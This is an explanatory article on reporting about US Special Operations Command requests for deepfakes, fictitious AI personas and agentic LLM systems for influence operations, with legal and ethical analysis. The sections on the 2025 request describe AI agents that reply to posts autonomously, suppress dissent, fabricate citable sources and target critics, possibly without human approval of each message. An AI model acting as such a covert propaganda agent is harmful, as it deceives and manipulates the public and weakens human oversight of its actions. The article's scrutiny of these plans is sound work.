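# The Intercept's reporting on US Special Operations Command seeking AI personas and deepfakes

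## Special Operations Command, influence operations and procurement notices

The journalist Sam Biddle wrote three stories for The Intercept, an American investigative news site, about documents in which US special operations forces told industry what AI tools they wanted for influencing people online. *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (6 March 2023) reported that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) was inviting proposals for deepfakes, forged recordings made with machine learning, to use in influence operations. *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (17 October 2024) covered a 76-page wish list from SOCOM's most secretive component, which wanted software to create fictitious internet users. *Pentagon Document* (25 August 2025) described a SOCOM request for AI systems that could run much of a propaganda campaign by themselves.

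The stories drew attention because American officials had spent years warning that deepfakes could destabilise democracies, and the Pentagon was paying for tools to detect them. The Intercept called the 2023 document a "nearly unprecedented instance" of any government openly signalling that it wanted to use the technology offensively. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, credited the story with confirming for the first time that the US military was exploring the use of deepfakes to deceive certain foreign audiences. SOCOM had disclosed the plan itself, in a public notice to companies.

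### The command and its influence mission

SOCOM organises, equips and oversees the special operations forces of all the US armed services, including the Navy SEALs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Congress created it in 1986 because members worried about the standing of these forces in defence planning and wanted units from different services to work together better. Its commander is a four-star officer who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. The 2024 wish list came from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the part of SOCOM responsible for its most secret missions.

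Influencing foreigners is one of SOCOM's official tasks. Throughout the period of the three stories, the military called this Military Information Support Operations, or MISO. USSOCOM's *Core Activities*, a public web page, defines MISO as conveying "selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately their behaviour, in the originator's favour. The audience may be a government, a group or a single person. The definition does not require the message to be true or the audience to know who sent it. In *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, a set of slides from 2022, SOCOM's programme manager for MISO equipment, Lieutenant Colonel Shelton Richards, said more bluntly that the aim on the battlefield is to "deceive, confuse, disrupt and demoralize" enemy fighters.

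Military information support operations (MISO) were called psychological operations until 2010, when the Pentagon dropped the name, partly to shed its bad associations. It restored the name in December 2025 with a memorandum from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). Under the memorandum, the two terms mean the same thing. The 2023 and 2025 documents predate the change, so they list SOCOM's requests under the heading of MISO.

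In 2018, according to a column in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, SOCOM became responsible for fielding this capability worldwide for the whole Defense Department. In February 2019 General Raymond Thomas, then SOCOM's commander, described the command as the coordinating authority for "messaging and countermessaging", meaning that it led the planning and recommended improvements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) reported that SOCOM had the same role in two other missions, counterterrorism and countering weapons of mass destruction.

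The Joint MISO Web Operations Center, which dates from 2018, handles the online part of the work. Its teams use social media, mobile apps and websites to influence people abroad. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022), the military's combatant commands, most of which cover a region of the world, pay for their own people, while SOCOM pays for shared core capabilities, assessing results and managing the programme. SOCOM publicly acknowledges that it conducts internet-based MISO with US Southern Command, whose area includes Central and South America. In August 2020 a council of senior officers approved 17 steps for bringing the centre to full strength, one of which was to integrate research and "emerging capabilities". By December 2022 nine of the steps remained unfinished, partly because the centre was short of staff.

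A fuller review, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command Joint Military Information Support Operations Web* (2023), followed in June, three months after Biddle's first story. It concluded that the centre met the commands' basic needs but fell short on new technologies, cybersecurity and round-the-clock operation. The centre also had no common standards for web operations and no way to enforce any. The inspectors wanted the Pentagon's policy office to set parameters for "non-attributed" operations, in which the audience does not learn that the US military is behind the message. SOCOM was asking for deepfakes while the Pentagon's own inspectors thought the rules for its existing undeclared messaging were inadequate.

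### The technologies

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with machine learning to pass for a genuine recording. Deepfake video technology arrived in 2017. In the usual method, as The Intercept describes it, a user feeds images of one person into a program, which learns the face well enough to lay a lifelike copy of it over someone else's. The user can then make the target appear to say or do almost anything. At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a crude deepfake circulated that showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender.

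An AI persona is an invented online person whose face, voice or posts come from AI. The best-known source of such faces is StyleGAN, a program that the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2019. It learns from a very large collection of photographs and produces portraits of people who don't exist. According to The Intercept, Facebook said within a year of StyleGAN's release that it had removed a network of accounts that used the technology for profile pictures. Generated faces appeal to people who run fake accounts because an image search can't trace them to a real owner, as it may with a stolen photograph.

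A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, follows instructions to generate text on nearly any subject and in nearly any tone. Agentic AI carries out tasks of several steps with little human direction, often using an LLM to choose each step and operate other software. In an influence campaign, an operator could ask an LLM to draft a post, whereas an agentic system could scan a conversation, choose whom to answer, and write and publish the reply itself.

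### Signs of interest before 2023

Senior officers had discussed digital persuasion for years. On 11 April 2018 Lieutenant General Kenneth Tovo, the head of Army Special Operations Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the force was studying how to "get beyond loudspeakers and leaflets". The transcript, *Senate Hearing 115-859*, shows that Senator Martin Heinrich had asked how SOCOM was changing its information operations to compete with those of adversaries. Tovo replied that the force had invested "fairly heavily" in its psychological operations troops, and that SOCOM had given them tools to analyse social media, see where opinion was moving and then potentially influence it "with our own products".

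Biddle quoted that answer in 2023, but without the next sentence, in which Tovo said much of the difficulty was getting "the appropriate authorities and permissions". Better software would not have provided those permissions, and Tovo said the troops already had the knowledge and skills.

Soon afterwards, one of SOCOM's early AI projects set out to show that software could automatically pick out threat messages for the web operations centre, according to Defense Media Network. In May 2020 General Richard Clarke, who had succeeded Thomas as commander, told an industry conference that SOCOM was fighting three wars: one against extremism, one for talent and a "war for influence", as reported by Garamone (2020) in *Special Ops will remain integral to strategy, USSOCOM commander says*. During his earlier service in Afghanistan, Clarke had devoted 90 percent of his thinking to raids and destroying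 enemy forces. On a recent visit, he had found commanders spending 60 percent of their time on information, including what the Taliban and the Afghan population were thinking and how to affect it. Clarke said special operators would need AI and machine learning tools for this work.

Defense One's *How AI Will Soon Change Special Operations* (2020) reported that SOCOM was about to open an office that would apply AI to translation, to the contents of captured laptops and phones, and to collecting and countering Taliban messages. Clarke wanted to know in real time what the enemy was saying publicly "so we can counter that messaging". The command already had more than 30 projects that used some AI.

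Most of this concerns reading messages rather than producing them. The Cipher Brief reported that Clarke spoke of making sure American "messages resonate", but none of these reports describes the general asking for forged video or invented people. SOCOM made that request in October 2022, when it added a section on MISO to a procurement notice it had first published in 2020.

### How a broad agency announcement works

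The notice was a broad agency announcement, a standing public list of research that an agency may fund, with an invitation to send in proposals. Publishing one does not commit the agency to buy anything. DEFTECH's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces*, a listing on a North Carolina state website, gives the terms. SOCOM issued the notice, numbered USSOCOM-BAAST-2020, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing. Companies, universities, individuals and government laboratories could respond, and the notice was to stay open for five years, until 31 December 2025.

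Biddle's first story came with a copy of the version then in force, Amendment 3 of 15 February 2023, published as The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). Its 23 pages cover sensors, biometrics, night vision, robots and foldable electric motorcycles, with one bullet point on deepfakes.

To respond, a company first submitted an online form and a "quad chart", a four-box summary of the technology and why special operators needed it, who would build it, what it would cost in each fiscal year, and how long it would take. The company could attach one page of technical detail. SOCOM's reviewers used the chart to judge quickly whether the idea was relevant, and asked the companies they selected for a white paper of up to five pages covering the technical approach, risks, team, rough cost and schedule. They would then ask some of those companies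 for a full proposal. For charts received by 31 May 2023, SOCOM planned its reviews for 1 June to 31 August, with about 30 days for each round.

SOCOM preferred projects with a total cost of $3 million to $15 million and a length of 24 to 60 months. These were not hard limits. A company could go outside them if it explained why, at the risk that SOCOM would not consider it for an award. SOCOM also wanted work at technology readiness levels 2 to 6, on a scale of maturity that runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use):

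| Level | What the developers have at that point |
|---|---|
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative |
| 3 | Studies and laboratory work showing that the critical parts could function |
| 4 | Basic components that work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components that work together in a realistic simulated setting |
| 6 | A prototype tested in a relevant environment |

A project that met all of SOCOM's preferences would end at level 6 with a tested prototype, three levels short of a tool proven in use. If SOCOM had chosen a deepfake proposal in the summer of 2023 and signed a contract that autumn, the prototype would have been due between autumn 2025 and autumn 2028, although a company adapting commercial software might have been quicker.

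SOCOM was still looking for technology its operators could have within five to seven years. The criterion it called "of paramount importance" included the probability that a project would pass into a regular acquisition programme or a working military system. Awards also depended on money, and the last line of the notice before the appendix is a warning that "Higher Command priorities may preclude awards".

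Around that time, SOCOM's equipment programme for MISO was paying for portable radio and television transmitters, loudspeakers and media production kits, which look rather old-fashioned beside the wish list. Richards put the programme's budget at about $3.4 million for fiscal year 2022 and $8.5 million for 2023, research and procurement combined. The slides list AI as an area of interest but give it no budget line of its own. Other SOCOM offices, including the science and technology directorate that issued the notice, had their own funds, so the slides do not rule out a purchase by another office.

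A notice of this kind is good evidence of what SOCOM wanted and roughly how soon, but not that it bought, built or used anything. A contract award, or a budget line that names the technology, would show a purchase. To establish use, investigators would have to trace accounts or recordings to US forces, or an official would have to admit to them. Use can also come before a request. Pentagon contractors had already put AI-generated faces on fake Twitter accounts, as The Intercept reported, before SOCOM added deepfakes to its list.

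## What the three documents asked for

The 2023 deepfake request and, almost certainly, the 2025 AI agent request come from successive versions of the broad agency announcement that SOCOM opened in 2020. Biddle's 2024 story concerns a separate list, which JSOC drew up for companies interested in doing research with it.

### The 2023 notice: deepfakes and hijacked devices

SOCOM's request for deepfakes is section 4.3.1.4 of the notice, on page 16 of the copy that The Intercept published. It appears alongside electronic warfare, directed energy weapons and offensive hacking in a part on "next generation effects", meaning the things operators can do to an adversary. The request is one sentence and three bullet points long.

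SOCOM says in the opening sentence that it wants technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". Disinformation is deliberately false information, and American officials usually use the word for what adversaries do. The word here is SOCOM's, not The Intercept's. Each of the bullet points describes something for SOCOM to do to other people, which makes it hard to read the phrase as a garbled request for defences against disinformation.

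SOCOM first asked for a way to collect scattered data from social media, local media and other open sources so that its MISO staff could craft and direct messages. It then asked for "a next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology", which it would use to produce messages and conduct influence campaigns through "non-traditional channels". Finally, it wanted to "takeover" Internet of Things devices, which are network-connected objects such as cameras, speakers and appliances. SOCOM would use data from these devices to learn "what messaging might be popular and accepted" among local people.

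Biddle's story for The Intercept describes this as a plan for internet propaganda with deepfake videos, which is a natural reading but narrower than the text. The deepfake bullet point mentions neither video nor the internet, and SOCOM did not define "non-traditional channels". Elsewhere in the notice, SOCOM asked for small drones and ground vehicles that could broadcast radio and television, reach mobile phones, play sound through loudspeakers and project holograms. A forged message might therefore have reached its audience through local television rather than social media.

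The story also leaves out the limit that ends each of the three bullet points, "in relevant peer/near peer environments". Biddle's quotations stop before it every time. In US military usage a peer or near-peer is a state with comparable forces, chiefly China or Russia, so SOCOM had competition with major powers in mind. The limit is loose, because in a neighbouring section SOCOM describes such contests as covering "all phases and levels of conflict", which includes much that is short of open war, and a "relevant environment" could be a third country where the powers compete for influence.

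The posted copy also differs slightly from the document that the story describes. Biddle wrote that SOCOM "quietly" added the section in October 2022 under the heading "Advanced technologies for use in Military Information Support Operations (MISO)". The posted copy is the February 2023 version, Amendment 3, and its heading is "Military Information Support Operations (MISO)". SOCOM dated Amendment 2 to 18 October 2022. The entry for it in the change log on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website, lists a new contracting officer and a new email address but no new technology, so "quietly" is fair. For Amendment 3, the log lists changes only to the closing date and the submission instructions. If the log is complete, the request itself did not change between October and February. The passages that Biddle quotes from the body of the section match the posted copy, and the difference in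 heading, though unexplained, does not affect what SOCOM wanted.

### JSOC's 2024 list: people who do not exist

The persona request, *User-Generated Content Support (Imagery, Video, and Voice)*, takes up two of the 76 pages in JSOC's list. It is item 651.1, with intelligence as the lead organisation and "advanced analytics" as the category. JSOC wanted technology to generate "convincing online personas" for social media, networking sites and other online content.

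Each persona was to look like a unique human being who "does not exist in the real world". JSOC wanted photographs with several expressions, including some of the quality that government identity documents require, and video that looked like selfie footage. It also wanted matching backgrounds, either invented or copied from real places, with the right ambient sound. The customer would specify the location and traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. For the faces, JSOC named StyleGAN "or similar" technology. StyleGAN was five years old by then, so the still portraits were the easy part of the request. The result had to convince people and pass the automated checks on social media platforms. The quantities were small, starting at five sets of images, so JSOC was thinking of a few carefully made individuals rather than a mass of automated accounts.

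The only use JSOC gave for all this was to "gather information from public online forums". That is intelligence collection rather than persuasion, which fits with JSOC assigning the entry to intelligence. The entry does not mention MISO, messages or influence. The Intercept reported the stated use and noted that JSOC did not explain it further. But the story also mentioned the military's earlier propaganda accounts and SOCOM's deepfake request, so a reader could easily conclude that JSOC had asked for fictitious propagandists.

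The stated use is a little odd, because anyone can read a public forum without a face or a selfie video with a matching background. A persona this elaborate makes more sense if the operator expects to join a group and talk to its members. The technology would also let an operator use the same persona to spread a message, so the entry is evidence only of JSOC's declared purpose.

The list is also weaker evidence of a coming purchase than SOCOM's notice. JSOC's *2023 Technology Interest Items List* (2023), the previous year's edition, came with a statement that it was not a broad agency announcement. JSOC had prepared a secret version and an unclassified subset. The next unclassified list came out in September 2024, according to USSOCOM's *2024 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE)* (2024), a notice for a programme of cooperative research agreements with industry. The programme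 aimed partly to "inform industry internal investments", meaning what companies develop with their own money. A later notice, apparently for the same programme and carried by SAM Daily (2025), describes the event as voluntary and commits no government funds. The Intercept called JSOC's list a procurement document, but it was closer to a statement of interests.

### The 2025 request: agents that run a campaign

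The text of the agent request comes from The Intercept, which quoted it at length. Under the heading "Advanced Technology Augmentations to Military Information Support Operations", SOCOM asked for "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" that would increase the scale of influence operations. In a multi-LLM system, several language models each do a different job. SOCOM's reason was that online discussion moves too fast for its personnel to keep up, and a program could let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

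Put in order, the functions that SOCOM described make up most of a campaign:

1. The system scrapes the "information environment", which would include social media posts.
2. It analyses the situation.
3. It replies to posts with messages that serve MISO objectives.
4. It acts to "suppress dissenting arguments".
5. It produces source material that people can cite in support of friendly arguments.
6. It gathers information on individuals or groups who try to counter or discredit the messages, and uses what it finds to write a message aimed at them in particular.

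SOCOM also wanted a system that would rehearse campaigns on simulated copies of real individuals and groups. Agents with particular skills, personalities and cultural backgrounds would play the members of a team. The most ambitious request was for "comprehensive models of entire societies" that MISO planners could use to test different scenarios before sending anything out.

Some of these phrases are ambiguous. The Intercept put "suppress dissenting arguments" in its headline, but SOCOM gave no method for doing it in the published passages. The phrase comes between replying to posts and producing supporting material, which suggests out-arguing or drowning out opponents rather than getting their posts deleted. "Source material" could be an honest fact sheet or an article that only looks independent. In the second case, the same system would write both the argument and the evidence for it.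 SOCOM also wanted the program to access the "profiles, networks, and systems" of its critics. Reading public profiles is ordinary research, but getting into someone's systems would normally mean hacking.

This is very probably the amendment that the trade press reported that summer. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* covered a change to the broad agency announcement in late July 2025. According to HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, SOCOM posted Amendment 7 on 28 July, effective 1 August, and told companies that it contained "extensive changes". Biddle's story followed on 25 August. It describes a SOCOM wish list of sensors, directed energy weapons and other equipment for use within five to seven years, the same period as in the notice, and reports that the deepfake request was still there. Neither article gives an amendment number,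 so the match rests on dates and wording.

The Intercept and DefenseScoop wrote about different parts of the document. The passage on agentic AI that DefenseScoop quoted comes from a new subsection on autonomy in unmanned systems, where SOCOM wanted machines that could learn, navigate and recognise targets. DefenseScoop's article does not mention influence operations, so someone who read only that article would have thought SOCOM's interest in AI agents was about drones.

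It is less certain when SOCOM first added the influence agents to the notice. SOCOM had already revised its technology list in November 2023 and October 2024, and either revision could have introduced some of the language. The deepfake request was not a mistake, because SOCOM kept it while rewriting the list at least three times after Biddle's first story.

### How the requests differ

| | SOCOM, 2023 | JSOC, 2024 | SOCOM, 2025 |
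|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Influence, deception, disrupting communications, disinformation | Gathering information from public forums | Influence on a larger scale and in real time |
| People affected | Local populations where major powers compete; no audience named for the deepfakes | Not named, but presumably forum users | Foreign audiences, individual critics, whole societies |
| Work for the software | Collecting data, generating forged messages | Generating faces, video, backgrounds and sound | Collecting, analysing, writing, replying, rehearsing |
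| Work for people | Crafting and directing the campaign | Specifying the persona and operating it | Setting objectives and planning; no approval step in the published passages |

The biggest change is that the 2025 system would do work the earlier documents left to people. In 2023 SOCOM wanted tools that would "enable MISO to craft and direct" operations, so a person would still read the data, choose the message and decide where to send it. JSOC's personas also needed a person to operate them. The 2025 system would read a post and answer it by itself, which SOCOM justified on the grounds that people are too slow. If an officer had to approve every reply, SOCOM would lose much of the speed it wanted. SOCOM told The Intercept that its AI tools operate under human oversight, which could mean that people approve each message or only that they set the objectives and watch the results.

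The requests also differ on whether SOCOM meant to deceive enemy forces or persuade civilians. The 2023 notice could cover both. It uses battlefield terms such as "digital deception", "communication disruption" and "the tactical edge", and a forged order from an enemy commander would fit the deepfake bullet point well. But SOCOM also wanted data from civilians, the "local populaces", so that it could write messages they would accept. The word "tactical" does not exclude civilians either. Richards's 2022 slides on MISO equipment list two kinds of tactical target, enemy combatants and the enemy population, and give the aim with the population as "winning hearts and minds".

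The operators in JSOC's entry might work from an austere field site, an operations centre or the rear, but they would meet people on public forums rather than on a battlefield. The 2025 wording points even more clearly to civilians. The system would answer dissenting arguments, which soldiers in combat do not post, and model an entire society, which is unnecessary for misleading an enemy unit about the direction of an attack. SOCOM could use parts of the system for military deception, but most of the functions it described are for winning public arguments.

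### Contracts, the extended deadline and the agentic AI trial

No known contract award traces back to any of these requests, and HigherGov's public page for the SOCOM notice lists none. This is weak evidence that none was made, since a classified award would not appear there and an unclassified one might be described too vaguely to recognise.

A search for military influence contracts turns up some that look related. One order, worth about $9 million, pays for expert advice to SOCOM on MISO and civil affairs. Its number on HigherGov dates it to fiscal year 2020, before SOCOM asked for deepfakes. IWTSD, a separate Pentagon office that funds technology for irregular warfare, made another award under its own announcement. In November 2022 it gave Moonshot CVE USA, a company in Washington, $578,620 for a tool to identify groups at risk of radicalisation or of hostile influence campaigns online.

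SOCOM's science and technology office could afford to develop a deepfake tool or an agent system, but not many such projects at once unless another part of SOCOM helped to pay. *Science & Technology Deep Dive* (Strahan, 2025), a set of slides by SOCOM's deputy director for science and technology, divides the office's research into five areas. The area that includes MISO has the smallest budget, about $12 million a year, which also covers directed energy, electromagnetic warfare, offensive cyber and conventional weapons effects. A project at the top of the notice's preferred range, $15 million over five years, would use a quarter of that budget.

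In October 2023, SOCOM changed the legal authorities for the notice, and the current list covers prototypes and "follow-on production" as well as research. SOCOM could therefore use the same notice to fund a prototype and, if it succeeded, the finished product.

The notice did not end on 31 December 2025 as planned. SOCOM revised the section on the closing date in October 2024, and HigherGov now lists the deadline for submitting ideas as 29 October 2029. Strahan gives December 2030, which would fit a new five-year term from the end of 2025. No replacement notice has appeared.

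SOCOM also planned a trial of agentic AI for April 2026. On 15 December 2025 it published a request for information headed "Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Modular Capabilities for SOF", with replies due by 12 January (USSOCOM, 2025). The request was for TE 26-2, one of the technical experimentation events where SOCOM examines new technology through demonstrations and experiments. These events can lead to later investment, but taking part in one is not a sale.

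It is unclear whether the trial included influence work, because SOCOM left the details to an attachment and named no mission in the public summary. The word "modular" also appears in the passage on unmanned systems that DefenseScoop quoted, in which SOCOM wanted "modular, open integration" of AI, so the trial may have been mainly about drones and other machines. But Strahan lists technical experimentation among the key events for the research area that includes MISO, so SOCOM could have tested influence tools in such trials.

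## How officials, experts and other news outlets responded

SOCOM appears to have made no public comment on the requests for more than two years. In 2023 it did not reply to The Intercept. The Independent, a British news site, also contacted the command and reported no answer (Marcus, *US special forces may use deepfake technology for psy-ops, report says*). Johnston filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *Deepfake Technology* (2023), asking SOCOM for any documents since January 2020 on the impact of deepfakes in combat. SOCOM closed the request because it was already processing another one for the same information, and the public file contains no documents. The 2024 story on JSOC's invented people includes no SOCOM statement, and none has turned up elsewhere.

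SOCOM first responded in August 2025, when its spokesman Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". In the published part of the statement, Lessard neither disputed the document nor said whether SOCOM had bought or used anything on the list. He said that all such tools come under the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework, which requires "human oversight and decision-making", and that SOCOM's online MISO complies with US law and policy and does not target the American public.

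### The ban on domestic propaganda

US law leaves SOCOM a lot of room for propaganda abroad. Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, bars the Defense Department from spending its money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. Congress added the section in October 2009. A similar ban in annual spending laws, which the American advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) traces to 1951, also covers private contractors. This is relevant because Pentagon contractors put generated faces on some of the military's earlier fake accounts.

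Both bans concern propaganda inside the United States. Neither requires SOCOM to tell foreigners the truth or to identify itself as the source of its messages, so a campaign of forged videos abroad could be "aligned with U.S. law", as Lessard put it, if it broke no other rule. The covert action statute, another law that might apply, requires the president to approve secret operations and notify Congress. Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who wrote the Modern War Institute essay on Biddle's first story, thinks it probably wouldn't apply. Another provision treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, and Tramazzo expects it would exempt deepfakes made in support of a military campaign from the statute.

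Outsiders can't check Lessard's claim about policy because the Pentagon does not publicly post its main rules for this work. They are in Instruction O-3607.02, a controlled document issued in June 2016.

SOCOM can avoid targeting Americans more easily than it can avoid reaching them. Spanish speakers in Florida can read a post written for Latin America. Users share posts across borders, journalists quote them, and platforms recommend them to people SOCOM did not intend to reach. The Intercept warned of this risk in 2023, saying that Pentagon deepfakes might spread back to the United States.

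In its 2025 request, SOCOM sought a system that would study people who discredit its messages and then write messages to influence them. American researchers and reporters are among the people most likely to discredit those messages, and the published passage does not limit this function to foreigners. To keep Lessard's promise, the system would have to determine a critic's nationality before replying, which is hard if the critic is anonymous.

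### Whether the Responsible AI framework still stands

Lessard's assurance about human oversight depends on a framework that has since changed. The framework grew out of ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. At about the time of Lessard's statement, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was promising on its *Responsible AI* web page that the department would not develop or deploy AI unless it followed the 2020 principles.

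The framework is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy so that the military will adopt them faster. It is less clear whether it covers honesty towards the audience. An operator might consider a program trustworthy if it reliably posted false stories under invented names. Lessard also said the framework ensures transparency, but an undeclared campaign hides its source, so any transparency would have to be towards officials.

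The framework was also working poorly when Lessard cited it. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the GAO report, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), quotes the auditors' finding that the department's coordinating council for Responsible AI "did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department then counted 378 uses of AI.

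On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, that changed what "Responsible AI" means. Hegseth ordered the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit "lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

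An AI company that forbids its customers to run covert propaganda could not hold the military to that rule under an "any lawful use" contract. The law would then be the main limit on the military's influence operations, and the legal bans on propaganda apply only in the United States.

Hegseth did not abolish the framework, and GAO found that Pentagon guidance still assigned responsibility for it as of January 2026. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy leaves out ethics but does not explicitly rescind the department's older preference for meaningful human control, so commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) reported that Congress has required the department to write a new assessment framework for AI models that includes principles for ethical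 use.

Officials acknowledge that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The framework Lessard cited is therefore still formally in place, but it gives little reason to think a person would approve each message before an AI agent posted it.

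### The charge of hypocrisy

Biddle's main criticism was that the United States wanted the same tools it condemned when other countries used them. In 2018 Senator Marco Rubio had called deepfakes "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies". The following year Rubio and Senator Mark Warner wrote to 11 internet companies, urging them to draft policies for detecting and removing such videos.

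Some of the strongest warnings came after SOCOM published its request. In September 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement calling deepfakes "a growing challenge for all users of modern technology and communications". In January 2024 the State Department announced a framework for countering information manipulation by foreign states, and accused authoritarian governments of using such manipulation to "shred the fabric of free and democratic societies". The Intercept reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies that year for help against deepfakes, which the unit described as a significant threat to the department. SOCOM had also looked for ways to detect deepfakes.

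Most of these warnings concern deepfakes made by adversaries, and a government can consistently try to defend itself against those while wanting to make its own. The State Department's position is harder to reconcile with SOCOM's, because the department presented manipulation as something that sets authoritarian governments apart from democracies.

Daniel Byman, a professor of security studies at Georgetown University who sat on a State Department advisory board, said the conflict arose because much of the government needs the public to believe that it tells the truth as far as it knows it, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. He told The Intercept that there was "a legitimate concern that the U.S. will be seen as hypocritical", and that Americans might also become more suspicious of what their government tells them.

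That explains well how the contradiction arose but does little to justify it, because foreign audiences are unlikely to care that one department broke another's promise.

### Shared truth, proliferation and the case for matching rivals

Chris Meserole, who led the Brookings Institution's work on AI, told The Intercept in 2023 that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire". His objection is that forgeries do harm beyond the people they deceive. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, they have reason to doubt genuine recordings too, and a democracy depends on some agreement about what is real.

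*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao et al., 2023), a Brookings report that Meserole co-wrote, describes a related problem that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". A leader caught misbehaving on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. If the United States were known to make deepfakes, an adversary could more believably dismiss real evidence that Washington released against it.

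Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to JSOC's personas, saying such technology has "no legitimate use cases besides deception". Khlaaf expected American use of it to encourage other militaries to use it too. Max Rizzuto, who researches deepfakes at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had earlier compared the problem to nuclear nonproliferation.

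The nuclear comparison fits the technology itself poorly. Byman and colleagues estimate that someone with a reasonable background in machine learning could make deepfakes at scale with open-source code and perhaps $10,000 or less of computing hardware. Almost any country's intelligence agencies could do this, so American restraint would not keep the technology from anyone. Khlaaf's argument is stronger when applied to norms. Russia and China have already used deepfaked video and avatars in propaganda, but many governments have no known deepfake programme, and American use would make it harder to object if they started one.

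William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, told The Intercept that Russia and China were already running large influence efforts with AI. He said that groups linked to the Chinese state had designed systems for "public opinion warfare", and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

The story's best-documented example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal materials The New York Times had reported on that month. According to those materials, GoLaxy can scan public social media and quickly write replies that support the Chinese government's views and answer opposing arguments. The company has run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and has collected data on members of Congress. It privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, though companies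 have an incentive to exaggerate in sales pitches.

GoLaxy's reported functions are close to the ones SOCOM asked for, which supports Marcellino's point that the United States has a rival in this field but doesn't show that it needs a similar system. Brett Benson, a political scientist, and Brett Goldstein, a former Defense Department official, warned about GoLaxy in the same newspaper and proposed that government, universities and companies defend against foreign AI propaganda by mapping and countering it. Their proposal also calls for AI on a large scale, but not for undeclared messages. Khlaaf responded to the argument that such systems are necessary by saying that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", since a system bought to answer Chinese propaganda could do everything the Chinese system does.

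Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought that how worrying a deception is depends on who is being deceived. Lohn would not worry much if foreign soldiers were led to expect a raid by helicopter on Wednesday morning when it was coming by boat on Tuesday night. Militaries have always used such deception, and the false belief need last only a day or two. But this example covers little of the 2025 request, since SOCOM mostly wanted to win public arguments and model entire societies.

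### Tramazzo's case for deepfakes in war

Tramazzo, a former legal adviser within JSOC who was teaching at the US Naval War College, wrote the fullest reply to Biddle's first story. Writing in a personal capacity for the Modern War Institute, he called SOCOM's interest "not entirely scandalous", because the command often tries out technology for the rest of the military. He sorted deepfakes into five categories by whether the person shown is alive, dead or invented, and whether a real person has consented.

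| Who or what the deepfake shows | Tramazzo's example | Military use he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Living person, no consent | Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender | A terrorist leader appearing to say things that confuse fighters or put off recruits |
| Living person, with consent | Berkeley students made to dance like professionals | A commander who seems to be in several places at once |
| Dead person, no consent | Richard Nixon announcing that the Apollo 11 astronauts had died | A dead al-Qaeda leader criticising the group's fighters |
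| Dead person, with consent | Animated images of deceased relatives | A leader, killed in a war, who seems to be alive and giving guidance |
| Invented person or event | A pro-Russian blogger, "Vladimir Bondarenko", who never existed | None |

JSOC's invented personas belong in the last category. Tramazzo called it "worthy of special attention", but all the examples are Russian or Chinese, and it is the only category for which he offers no American use. The personas also fit poorly with his argument, which is about deceiving an enemy, because JSOC said it wanted them to collect information.

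Tramazzo accepted the use of deepfakes in armed conflict. The law of war permits deception, and a false picture of where a commander is, for example, could protect troops on the move and save lives. He attached legal conditions to some uses. Videos of the dead, for instance, must respect the customary rules against degrading treatment. With such limits, he wanted the military to develop deepfakes for tactical and operational use.

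He opposed using deepfakes in competition short of war. He thought they would add to what he called "information chaos" and damage US credibility, a risk that in peacetime "outweighs any benefits". He preferred the approach of General Laura Richardson, then head of US Southern Command, who had promised to tell the truth. By his reasoning, SOCOM should not use deepfakes in much of the major-power rivalry its request covers.

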